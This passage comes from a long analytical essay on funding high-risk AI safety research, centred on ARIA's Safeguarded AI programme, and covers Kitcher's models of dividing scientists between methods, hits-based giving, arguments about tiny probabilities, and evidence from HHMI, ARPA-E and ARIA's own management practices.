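The first three rows concern AI progress and politics, and ARIA changed its mind about them by watching what other people did. The next three are the claims the programme set out to test. More than two years after it began, the programme hasn't shown whether the sceptics are right about any of them. ARIA can reasonably reply that continuing with a plan that no longer suited the circumstances would have been wasteful, but anyone who cites the programme as evidence for or against guaranteed safe AI should know that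 the main experiments didn't take place.

Much of the original ambition for the tooling remains. Ammann still wants one framework that can describe physical systems, software and neural networks, and handle both known probabilities and uncertainty that can't be quantified. She compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. Specifications can still use the do-nothing baseline. The intended users are now mainly AI agents, so the software has to let many agents work on the same model in parallel, and it has to check each proof before storing it.

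She still lists grids, medical devices and transport as later applications. For climate, epidemics and the economy, she suggests the target may have to change from correctness to consistency. Software could then show that the parts of a climate model don't contradict one another, which would help scientists but would not limit the risk from an AI system that acts on the model's predictions.

The new plan also depends more on AI systems that ARIA doesn't control. Among other things, they would help with the models and specifications, which the proof checker can't confirm are correct. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are. She lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

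## When is it rational to fund research that will probably fail?

ARIA's bet was unlikely to pay off, but a project that will probably fail is still worth funding if success would be valuable enough and the money would achieve less elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which explains the policy of a large philanthropic funder, compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A grant's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so both grants have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented.

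This comparison treats each project as all or nothing. Funders usually add money to projects that already have some, so they need the marginal value, which is how much the next pound changes the chance of a good outcome. For example, another £1 million might raise one project's chance of success from 50% to 50.1% and a second project's from 2% to 3%. If success would be equally valuable in both, the £1 million is expected to do ten times as much good in the second project, even though that project will almost certainly fail.

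The change has to be one that wouldn't happen without the grant. If another funder was about to give the second project its £1 million, the grant mainly frees that funder's money for something else.

### Dividing scientists between methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a ruler who controlled every scientist should divide them between rival approaches. In his example, chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist working alone has a better chance with X-rays, so they all choose X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

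Each chemist made a sensible choice, but together they left the second method untried. The first few people to use X-rays raise the chance of success a lot, and the hundredth hardly raises it at all. Kitcher represents this with the curve

chance of success with n workers = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance the method would have with unlimited effort, and k is how quickly it responds to effort. If N workers are available and both methods have the same k, the best number to put on the better method is

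n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

The rest should work on the other method if kN is greater than ln p₁ − ln p₂. So dividing the workers is best if there are many of them, if the methods respond quickly, or if the weaker method isn't much worse.

People can therefore reasonably work on a theory they think is false. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no available force could move the continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than if everyone had given up, even if the arguments against drift really were strong at the time.

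### Splitting 100 units of money

The same curve works for money. Suppose that x units spent on incremental work give it a 0.5(1 − e^(−x/20)) chance of success, and y units spent on a long shot give it a 0.1(1 − e^(−y/20)) chance. With unlimited money, these chances would approach 50% and 10%. Suppose also that the two successes are independent and that either would be enough. These numbers are invented.

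| Incremental work | Long shot | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 49.7% |
| 90 | 10 | 51.4% |
| 72 | 28 | 52.5% |
| 50 | 50 | 50.9% |
| 0 | 100 | 9.9% |

The best split gives about 72 units to incremental work and 28 to the long shot, even though the long shot is at most a fifth as likely to succeed. If incremental work gets all 100 units, the last one adds only 0.017 percentage points to the overall chance of success. Moving that unit to the long shot would add about 0.25 points, 14 times as much.

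If the budget is below about 44 units, however, incremental work should get all of it, because that work is still improving fast enough. This threshold depends on how much progress a unit buys. If both kinds of work needed five times as much money to make the same progress, the threshold would be about 220 units, and a field with 100 should spend nothing on the long shot.

The split between incremental work and long shots applies to the whole field, not to each funder. If others have spent 90 units on incremental work and nothing on the long shot, a funder with ten units should put all ten into the long shot. If they have spent 60 on incremental work and 30 on the long shot, all ten should go to incremental work. A funder can therefore be right to back only long shots while believing that most of the field's money should go to incremental work.

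### Approaches that fail together

The result depends heavily on whether the two methods succeed independently. Kitcher simplified his algebra by assuming instead that they can't both succeed. With the numbers above, his formula gives a split of 66 and 34 and a much larger gain, because the long shot succeeds only when incremental work fails.

Real approaches are more likely to share causes of failure. For example, both might need five years before anyone deploys a dangerous AI system, or both might need companies to adopt the results. The table keeps each approach's chance of success the same and changes only how the two approaches are related. In the last three rows, both approaches fail if the shared condition doesn't hold.

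| Relation between the two approaches | Best split | Chance of success | Gain over incremental work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't both succeed | 66 / 34 | 56.3% | 6.7 points |
| Independent | 72 / 28 | 52.5% | 2.8 points |
| Both need a condition with an 80% chance | 75 / 25 | 51.6% | 1.9 points |
| Both need a condition with a 60% chance | 82 / 18 | 50.2% | 0.6 points |
| Both need a condition with a 50% chance | 100 / 0 | 49.7% | none |

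In the last row, fully funded incremental work succeeds whenever the condition holds, which leaves nothing for the long shot to rescue.

A funder should therefore ask how likely the long shot is to succeed if incremental work fails. In the 60% row, that chance is at most about 3%, even though the long shot's overall chance is up to 10%. This matters for Safeguarded AI because the new version of the programme relies on general-purpose AI systems to help write the models and specifications. Incremental work is supposed to make those systems reliable. If it fails, the programme's researchers might be working with systems they can't trust when people most need an alternative.

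### Would researchers divide themselves up?

No one assigns all scientists to methods, so Kitcher also asked whether selfish scientists would divide themselves sensibly between them. He imagined a prize for whoever solves the problem, with everyone who uses the successful method equally likely to win it. A crowded method is then less attractive because more people share its chance of winning. If two methods' chances of success rise quickly with effort and level off at 50% and 40%, 90 prize-seekers will settle with about 50 on the first method and 40 on the second, which is close to the best division.

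This works much less well for long shots. Suppose the 100 units above are 100 scientists. If they all do incremental work, each has a 0.497% chance of winning the prize, and a scientist who switched to the long shot while the others stayed put would have a 0.488% chance. So nobody switches, although the community would do better with about 30 people on the long shot. Kitcher's result holds only if the weaker method isn't too weak, which rules out many of the cases where a funder would want help.

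Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Strevens explains this and other reward systems as ways of dividing resources between research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. A second discovery of the same fact usually adds little, which helps justify giving the runners-up no credit.

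Critics have questioned both the models and the rule. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the defence assumes findings will replicate, while the priority rule systematically discourages people from checking. That would be a serious fault in safety research, where a false claim that a system is safe could be worse than no result. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) looks at how news of a discovery spreads and argues that the rule can disadvantage some scientists.

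Another problem is how much these models assume scientists know. In Kitcher's, they can tell how likely each method is to succeed with any number of workers. He replies that this idealises something people really do, since scientists often have a rough sense that too many or too few people are using a method. Michael Weisberg, who criticised both models with Ryan Muldoon, describes an alternative in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, in which scientists explore a landscape of research approaches and learn how good each one is only by trying it. This seems closer to the position of people choosing between plans for safe AI. It also makes exploration more valuable than Kitcher's model does, because trying an approach shows whether others should follow.

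Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. A funder is one of those institutions, and it can pay some scientists to work on the neglected method rather than rely on competition for a prize.

### One long shot or several?

In the cases so far, the first unit of money buys the most progress. Kitcher also considers a curve that starts slowly, rises quickly once a method has a critical mass of workers, and then levels off. A tenth of the full effort then gives less than 3% of the method's maximum chance of success, and half the effort gives half of that maximum.

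Whether a funder should concentrate its money depends on how a project's chance of success rises with funding. For example, a funder might have 28 units to spend on seven independent long shots, each with a 10% chance of success if fully funded.

| How the chance grows with money | One project gets all 28 units | Seven projects get four units each |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest at the start | 7.5% | 12.0% |
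| Slow until a critical mass, complete at 28 units | 10.0% | 3.8% |

Each percentage is the chance that at least one project succeeds. If four units pay for a useful theoretical paper, spreading the money is better. But if a project needs a team of engineers before anything works, seven small grants could produce seven groups that are all too small.

People also find it harder to leave a popular method when the alternative needs a critical mass of researchers, since one person who switches achieves almost nothing. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help because their whole group moves with them, and a large grant can have the same effect.

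### Paying in stages

A funder can usually pay for a prototype first and then decide whether to continue. What the funder learns from the prototype is valuable only if some possible result would change that decision.

Suppose a long shot costs 28 units, has a 10% chance of working, and would be worth 200 units if it worked. Funding all of it gives an expected return of 20 units, a loss of eight. Now suppose the first four units pay for a prototype, which succeeds 90% of the time if the approach can work and 20% of the time if it can't.

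The prototype then has a 27% chance of success. If it succeeds, the chance that the approach will work rises to one in three, and the other 24 units are well worth spending. If it fails, the chance drops to about 1.4%, and the funder should stop. On average the funder spends 10.5 units and gets back 18, so being able to stop turns an expected loss of eight into an expected gain of about 7.5.

The prototype has to test the difficult part. If 90% of hopeless approaches would also pass, a pass would leave the chance of success at 10%. The remaining 24 units would then have an expected return of only 20, so the funder should stop even after a pass, and would have had no reason to spend the first four units. This is a real danger for learned world models, because a proof about a small deterministic game shows that the software works but provides little evidence that anyone could model a city's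 electricity customers accurately enough.

Funders also need to decide in advance which results would make them stop. After a failure, a team can nearly always explain why the next version will be better, and by then the funder's staff may have defended the project in public. A useful rule for a project like the missing *Super Mario* prototype might be, "If after 18 months nobody has proved a limit on risk for a learned controller in a game involving chance, we won't fund the larger system." Stopping can also make sense without a failure, as when ARIA cancelled its machine-learning grant because it expected AI companies to develop many of the same abilities.

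Funding a project in stages takes extra time, which may be scarce if dangerous AI is only a few years away, and good people may not leave secure jobs for six months of funding. Coefficient Giving sometimes makes multi-year grants so that organisations can hire with confidence. One compromise is to promise a team enough money to finish a serious test, and make only the funding for expansion depend on the result.

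### What remains if the main goal fails

Research that misses its target can still be useful. A project that fails to build guaranteed safe AI might still produce a better proof checker, a verified piece of software, or convincing evidence that the approach doesn't work. If the team publishes that evidence, it can save other funders money.

These partial payoffs can determine whether a project is worth funding. If a project costs 28 units and has a 5% chance of a result worth 400, its expected return is 20 and it isn't worth funding. If it also has a 50% chance of producing software worth 30, its expected return rises to 35 and it is worth funding.

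The long shot should, though, be compared with a project that sets out to make the by-product. If a different team could produce the same software 90% of the time for the same 28 units, its expected return would be 27, still less than the long shot's 35. But if the chance of the main result is only 1%, the long shot's total falls to 19, and a funder who wants secure software should fund the other team. The same test applies to Safeguarded AI now that cybersecurity has become its first aim. Its cybersecurity projects should be at least as good as ordinary security research, unless the original goal still has enough chance of success to make up the difference.

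### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky made the general case for funding likely failures in *Hits-based Giving*, a 2016 essay published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He said the organisation was open to work that was more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value was high enough. He suspected that in philanthropy, as in venture capital, a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

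His argument is partly about what other funders can support. Governments have to justify their spending to voters, and companies have to make a profit. Philanthropists are freer to support ideas that are strange, unproven or decades from success. If an idea has strong evidence and expert support, somebody else has probably funded it already. Strong evidence is good in itself, but insisting on it leads a funder towards work where its money makes less difference at the margin.

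Karnofsky argued that a funder looking for hits shouldn't require strong evidence, defer to experts or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He also argued that the people who know a field best should make the decisions, because a committee will tend to remove unusual ideas. He accepted that such a funder will often look overconfident and underinformed, and runs a real risk of being both.

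The main weakness of funding long shots is that an excellent neglected idea and a bad idea can look the same from outside, since both have few supporters, little evidence and unconvinced experts. So scepticism from experts can't count in a project's favour, even if many past successes faced it. Karnofsky's safeguards are to study the case against an idea closely, consider the worst plausible result as well as the best, and be open about doubts.

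Coefficient Giving now makes a more cautious version of this argument. It still accepts high risks, but it doesn't fund a project unless it knows what success would look like. Its staff also forecast the odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases. The original argument doesn't assume that philanthropists are good at judging long shots, but it is less useful if they aren't.

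### When the default outlook is bad

Some people support long shots because they think current methods will probably not make powerful AI safe, so researchers should back whatever could work. Nate Soares seemed to value Dalrymple's 2022 plan for roughly this reason, though he had doubts about whether it would work technically.

The split of 100 units partly supports this. If unlimited money would give incremental work only a 20% chance of success instead of 50%, the best split becomes 58 units for incremental work and 42 for the long shot, whose share rises by half. Funding the long shot now raises the overall chance of success from 19.9% to 26.0%, a much larger gain than before.

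Even when the outlook is bad, a long shot with at most a 0.1% chance of success should get none of the 100 units, because even the last unit does more good in incremental work. A bad outlook also increases the value of every other approach that might succeed where current methods fail. Since any of them could work, an advocate has to show that this plan is more likely to work than the alternatives, including ones that nobody has tried yet.

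Plans can also do harm. Consider a project with a 1% chance of turning a failure into a success and a 2% chance of turning a success into a failure, perhaps because its methods also help people build dangerous systems. If the chance of success without the project is 50%, the project lowers it by 0.5 percentage points. If that chance is only 20%, the project raises it by 0.4 points. The project is worthwhile only if the chance of success without it is below one in three.

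Funders who agree about everything in a proposal can still disagree about whether to fund it, because some are more pessimistic about the outlook than others. This is dangerous when a project needs only one funder, because the most pessimistic funder is the most likely to go ahead and may also be the most mistaken about the outlook. Before funding a project that can do serious damage, funders should check whether others share their pessimism.

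### A few per cent is not a tiny probability

Philosophers disagree about whether expected value is a good guide when probabilities are extremely small. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets, which would certainly save one life, or on speculative research with a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, in which case funding it would almost certainly let one person die without benefiting anyone. The same is true if the number of future lives is finite but large enough.

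Wilkinson calls the general principle Fanaticism. It holds that for any sure gain and any positive probability, however small, a gamble with that probability of winning a big enough finite prize is better than the sure gain. He defends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. For instance, he argues that people who reject it must let events in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now change, affect which of today's options is better.

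Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* why it is hard to find a comfortable position on long shots. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 99.9%, then for one for 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only a thousandth, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting any extra life is less than 1 in 10²¹.

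Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, which means it would give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize.
- It is timid, which means it sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

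In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends the intermediate view that rational people may have a range of attitudes to extreme risks but can't be fanatical or anti-fanatical in the most comprehensive way.

None of this is a reason to reject a project with a 5% chance of success. The dying person still has a 5% chance after about 3,000 of the 50,000 trades. To match a guaranteed benefit, a 5% chance needs a prize only 20 times as valuable, and people can often judge whether one result would be 20 times as valuable as another. A chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ needs a prize 10¹⁰⁰ times as valuable, and nobody has evidence about anything on that scale. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares decision theory to classical mechanics, which works well for ordinary objects but goes wrong at very high speeds. Similarly, decision theory could be right about research grants even if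 it is wrong about the devil's last ticket.

Dalrymple gave his 2022 plan about a 30% chance of success. Even if the plan depended on six independent premises with only a 30% chance each, its chance would be about 1 in 1,400. That would be a poor bet for most purposes, but people insure their houses against rarer events. Intuition is an unreliable guide to small probabilities. Wilkinson cites studies in which many people treated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk, and refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

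A small donor has very little effect on the chance of success. At the best split of the 100 units, one more unit raises that chance by about 0.06 percentage points. If a unit is £1 million, a gift of £1,000 raises it by about 6 in 10 million. But a thousand such gifts add up to a unit, and if every donor followed a rule of ignoring effects this small, the project would get nothing. The argument becomes fanatical only when the chance of success would still be minute if everyone who might contribute did so.

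### Estimates that nobody can check

The argument for funding long shots is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, and people can get those wrong in several ways.

One mistake is to multiply the probability of a small success by the payoff of a large one. A team might reasonably give itself a 30% chance of building a verified controller. If it then multiplies that 30% by the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe, it leaves out the chance that companies would adopt the controller and that adoption would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. If that chance is one in ten, the team has overstated the project's expected value tenfold.

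Choosing between proposals makes such errors worse. Suppose 1,000 proposals each have a 1% chance of success, and reviewers judge 990 of them correctly but mistakenly give the other ten a 10% chance. A funder that picks the ten highest-rated proposals will fund only the misjudged ones. It will expect about one success, when the true expected number is 0.1.

A further problem with very large payoffs is that advocates can offset any drop in a project's estimated chance of success by raising the estimated payoff. If critics show that the project is 1,000 times less likely to succeed than its advocates thought, the advocates can answer that the future contains at least 1,000 times as many people as they had counted. A calculation that favors a project no matter how unlikely it is to succeed is not a reason to fund that project in particular.

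Low probabilities are also hard to test. If someone claims that one in ten of their projects will succeed, it would take 29 failures in a row before their record had less than a 5% chance of occurring if the claim were true. For a claim of one in 100, it would take 299. A forum post called *How many hits does hits based giving get* proposed a study of how such giving works in practice. Such a study can help with a large portfolio of grants, but the world gets only one attempt at some AI safety plans.

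Funders can still test the steps along the way. A team that gives its plan a 10% chance of success should be able to say what it expects to prove this year, how confident it is, and which result would lower its estimate to 2%. If no result would lower it, the estimate doesn't depend on evidence, and the funder shouldn't rely on it.

The estimate of the long shot's chance doesn't have to be precise. In the illustration, spending 28 of the 100 units on the long shot is better than spending nothing on it as long as its chance with unlimited money is above about 2.7%, so a funder who believed 10% could be wrong by a factor of three and still be right to fund it. If the true figure is 1%, the spending lowers the overall chance of success only from 49.7% to 49.0%. The loss is small because more money would add little to incremental work. If both kinds of work needed twice as much money for the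 same progress, a 72/28 split with a 1% long shot would lower the chance of success from 45.9% to 42.0%.

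## What do funders' records show about high-risk research?

A funder can't check a 10% estimate against a single project, but it can look at how tolerance for failure has worked in other fields. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), the best-known comparison, looked at biology. It compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research.

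HHMI chooses people instead of projects. It appoints them for five years, is lenient at the first review, and reduces funding gradually for anyone it drops. An NIH grant pays for a particular project over a shorter period, and a scientist whose project fails may not get another.

The study compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, weighted so that the two groups had similar records beforehand. After their appointment, the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more "flops", meaning papers that did worse than their least-cited work from before the appointment. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the share of their papers in the top 1% was about 40% higher than the comparison group's, while the share that were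 flops was about the same.

This is good evidence that something about HHMI's support helps, but HHMI didn't choose the scientists at random, and its selectors may have noticed promise that publication records don't show. An appointment also brings money, time and prestige, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure.

### Why novel work looks worse at first

Funders who judge research by early citations may undervalue unusual work. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of less closely related journals. For example, a paper that cites both a knot theory journal and an enzyme chemistry journal might qualify.

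Wang and colleagues applied this measure to 1,056,936 articles published in 2001. Citation counts varied more among novel papers than among other papers, and novel papers were more likely to be among the most cited in the long run. But they were less likely to be highly cited in their first few years, and they tended to appear in journals with lower average citation rates. A funder that counts citations after three years could therefore stop funding some of its best projects.

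The measure misses some kinds of originality. A mathematician who proves a surprising theorem while citing only the usual journals would count as conventional. The study also covers only published papers, so it leaves out risky projects that produced nothing to publish. It can therefore show that novel papers are more likely to become hits, but it can't show the same for novel projects.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, analysed more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015 to see whether funders keep supporting risky work. They used four measures of risk, such as whether a scientist had moved away from their earlier research. By all four, NIH renewed risky grants less often than safer ones, and the gap was larger for inexperienced investigators and newer areas of research. Some of those refusals may have been right, because a risky project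 that has clearly failed shouldn't always get more money. Still, scientists who see this pattern have a reason to propose safer work.

### Managers who can stop a project

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which the US government modelled on DARPA, lets programme directors choose projects and change them as they go, whereas HHMI picks people and mostly leaves them alone. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, describe the directors' powers as options to abandon a project, or to shrink or extend its budget or timetable. Most public funders intervene much less once they have made a grant.

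In Grove (2026), *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, Steven Chu, who set up ARPA-E as US energy secretary, describes how the agency managed its projects. Managers reviewed each project every quarter and asked which steps had to succeed for the project to succeed. They pushed researchers to try those steps first, because researchers otherwise tend to do the easy parts and get a good progress report. If a crucial step failed, ARPA-E stopped funding the project but didn't hold the failure against the researcher's next proposal.

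Directors can also choose proposals that a committee would reject. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal scores of 9, 9, 2 and 2, and another proposal four scores of 6. A committee that ranks by average score will prefer the second, but the first may be the better long shot. Goldstein and Kearney studied ARPA-E's internal selection data in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*. They report that directors tended to fund proposals on which experts disagreed more, and seemed to prefer ones that reviewers called "creative". These choices did not significantly reduce short-term performance.

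That result is encouraging for plans based on world models, about which experts disagree sharply. But it is only weak evidence about long-term outcomes, and a moderate negative effect could be too small to show up in the data. The directors were also choosing among energy projects, where reviewers have a fairly good shared idea of what counts as success, such as a working battery.

Less evidence supports the model as a whole. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) considered the agency's empowered directors and active management important, but concluded that such features don't ensure success and that an agency without them could still succeed. An official who spent 11 years at other ARPAs before helping set up one for health wrote in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology) that there were too few such agencies to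 learn from.

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues conclude that the funding model suits mission-oriented research on a "nascent S-curve" in an inefficient innovation system. An S-curve describes a technology that improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it matures. The model therefore suits technologies in the early, slow phase that existing institutions are failing to develop. Proofs about AI systems in the physical world fit this description well. A plan to model a whole society may not have an S-curve yet, since nobody knows which technology would do it.

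### Famous successes and missing failures

Supporters of DARPA often point to the internet. Terence Kealey, a critic quoted by Grove, replies that Paul Baran and Donald Davies had independently developed packet switching, the method the internet uses to move data, at other organisations. He asks whether DARPA made the technology arrive sooner. His question is hard to answer because DARPA had strongly resisted systematic evaluation, as economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2019.

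Even if DARPA deserved all the credit for them, a list of successes would be a poor guide to how often high-risk research succeeds, because it leaves out the failures. Suppose nine out of ten celebrated breakthroughs came from high-risk projects. If 95 out of every 100 projects were high-risk, the cautious projects would still have succeeded about twice as often.

Goldstein and three co-authors came closer to this in a 2020 article in *Nature Energy*. They followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 and compared them with rejected applicants and with other clean-technology start-ups. The funded companies patented more than every comparison group. They also did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than the other start-ups. The rejected applicants may have had worse ideas, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the money. An ARPA-E spokesperson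 told *Physics Today*, for its article "ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone", that the study left out start-ups that grew from university research the agency had sponsored.

Chu prefers to cite the private money that followed ARPA-E's grants within months. The agency's projects attracted $1.8 billion between 2009 and 2016. This shows that investors thought the projects were worth funding, but not how much they would have invested without the agency. Kealey worries that public grants to companies sometimes replace private research spending.

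### How ARIA applies its tolerance for failure

ARIA's founding law, passed in 2022, lets it give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure", as ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) explains. The UK government gave it £800 million over five years and has since promised £1.2 billion over the next four. By March 2026, ARIA had approved 15 programmes, including Safeguarded AI.

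ARIA spent £152 million in the year to March 2026, about £32 million less than Parliament had authorised. It doesn't try to spend its full allowance, because its programme directors need to be able to stop or shrink projects during the year. This is a sensible rule for a funder of long shots, since an agency that had to spend everything by March would have a reason to keep weak projects going.

ARIA's programme directors usually serve three to five years, and they publish a programme's thesis for comment before asking for a budget. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, told MPs that the test for approving a programme is whether its success alone would justify the agency's existence if everything else failed. ARIA also avoids making decisions by committee, which Ilan Gur, then its chief executive, said would make the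 research less varied. Its climate-cooling programme has an outside oversight committee that can publish concerns at any time but can't stop a project.

ARIA's directors review their projects every quarter and rate them red, amber or green. Gur told MPs that one director had decided within six months that two of his projects weren't what he had expected, and had moved to close them. ARIA is therefore willing to stop work, and the cancelled part of Safeguarded AI is a larger example.

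ARIA's leaders have been less consistent about what counts as failure. Gur told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the only failure was to see that something wasn't working and do nothing. Clifford said that a programme has failed if nobody else wants to take it over after three to five years. Cancelling the machine-learning work was a success by Gur's standard, but whether Safeguarded AI succeeds by Clifford's depends on who pays for its tools after 2027. Neither standard accounts for what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

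ARIA has begun to use interim measures. Pippy James, now its deputy chief executive, told Grove that the agency looks at whether new research communities form, new technologies emerge and investment follows. She counted 15 companies created through ARIA and nine others that had set up a UK headquarters after working with it. In 2025–26 the agency also introduced a yearly evaluation of each programme and added overly passive portfolio management to its list of top strategic risks.

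Outsiders have mostly examined ARIA's finances and governance. The National Audit Office audits its accounts, and in mid-2026 outside reviewers were assessing its board's effectiveness. The Commons committee questioned its leaders in September 2025, and the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee did so in November 2024 and September 2026. None of this is an independent evaluation of whether ARIA's research achieves more than other research would have. According to Grove, the founding law lets the agency avoid ministerial review for its first decade. George Freeman, a former science minister who backed ARIA, wants it to answer to Parliament for its strategy and performance.

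Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, told the Lords that the agency "still has to prove its existence", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). It is too early to expect world-changing results from programmes that may need ten years. But ARIA could already record what a later evaluator would need, such as forecasts for each project and what became of the applicants it narrowly rejected.

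The independence of ARIA's leaders matters too. Its chair, Matt Clifford, announced on 7 September 2026 that he would step down, after an MP raised concerns about his new job at Anthropic (*Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, Times Higher Education, 2026). ARIA had decided the year before to leave some of Safeguarded AI's planned work to companies like Anthropic. Such decisions are easier to trust if nobody overseeing them works for one of the companies.

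ARIA isn't an obvious funder of pure theory. Clifford told MPs that ARIA doesn't try to do basic research, and Fisher says it depends on UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, for that. Safeguarded AI pays for mathematics because its tools require new mathematics. Fisher may be unusually sympathetic to funding such work, as she created HACMS and a DARPA programme on probabilistic programming.

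### Other money for AI safety

In February 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for technical AI safety research, starting with a 300-word expression of interest, and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Most of the call's 21 research areas involved experiments on existing kinds of AI system, but the list also included theoretical work on what training tends to produce and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. The organisation's general policy is to accept a high chance of failure. It can follow that policy even though the call mostly asked for incremental work, because a funder can take risks on unproven people and methods within a conventional topic.

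The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which had over £27 million for about 60 projects in February 2026, or about £450,000 each if all of it goes to them. Its backers include AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its research agenda covers experiments and theory, including computational complexity, game theory, learning theory and cryptography. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, which suits a mathematician with a few colleagues better than a team building a complete gatekeeper.

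LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors who included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. These donors chose an organisation and its leader, Yoshua Bengio, and left most research decisions to them, which makes their approach more like HHMI's than ARPA-E's.

| Funder | Money | What the funder chooses | Room for theoretical or formal work |
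|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | £1.2 billion over four years, for all fields | A programme director, who then chooses projects | Yes, if a programme needs it |
| Coefficient Giving | About $40 million in its 2025 call | Proposals in 21 areas | Some areas, including moonshots |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | About 60 separate projects | Yes, across several branches of mathematics |
| LawZero's donors | About $30 million at launch | An organisation and its leader | Yes, because LawZero's approach rests on theory |

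The funders overlap. For example, Schmidt Sciences has supported both LawZero and the Alignment Project. An applicant therefore has fewer independent chances than there are funders, and a mistaken belief shared by a few people could leave a good approach unfunded.

### Does the evidence transfer to AI safety?

Some of the general evidence should apply to AI safety. Averaging reviewers' scores puts proposals that divide reviewers at a disadvantage in any field, and scientists who fear losing their funding will probably avoid long shots whatever they study. But the other findings are harder to use because AI safety differs from biology and energy research.

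The benefits of novel research often arrive late, and research on AI safety may have a deadline. Gur's example of patience was DARPA's support for mRNA technology, which proved useful in a pandemic about a decade later. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody deploys a dangerous AI system, after which new safety methods are too late. Research that needs three years has a 73% chance of being ready in time, and research that needs ten has a 35% chance. The slower project would have to be about twice as valuable to be equally worth funding. Long HHMI-style appointments therefore look less attractive for AI safety than for biology, unless the funder expects the deadline to be distant.

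Active management also relies on useful measures of progress. A manager at ARPA-E can measure how much energy a battery stores and how many times it can be recharged. Parts of the plans in this field have similar measures, such as how tight a proved limit on risk is, how long a proof takes to check, or how many flaws a red team finds in verified software. ARPA-style management should work well for those parts. A manager would find it harder to tell each quarter whether a theory of abstraction is getting closer to a readable model of the world, and demanding visible progress may push researchers towards theorems that are easy to prove. Chu's rule of attempting the crucial step first still helps. For a learned world model, that step would be to predict how a real system responds to an intervention the model has never seen, and researchers would attempt it before working for years on faster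 proofs.

The lack of a market test may be the hardest difference to deal with. ARPA-E and ARIA both treat follow-on investment as a sign of success, and a better battery can make money for whoever buys it. Preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who paid nothing, so investors may ignore a method that works. They may also rush to fund a method because it makes AI systems more capable. Under Clifford's definition of failure, a programme director has a reason to prefer verified software that companies will buy over a safety guarantee that nobody has to use. Freeman points out that DARPA has the US defence procurement budget behind it and ARIA doesn't. Certified AI controllers would need a similar source of demand, such as a regulator that requires them or a grid operator that can't get insurance without them.

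## Should the money go to incremental work on existing models instead?

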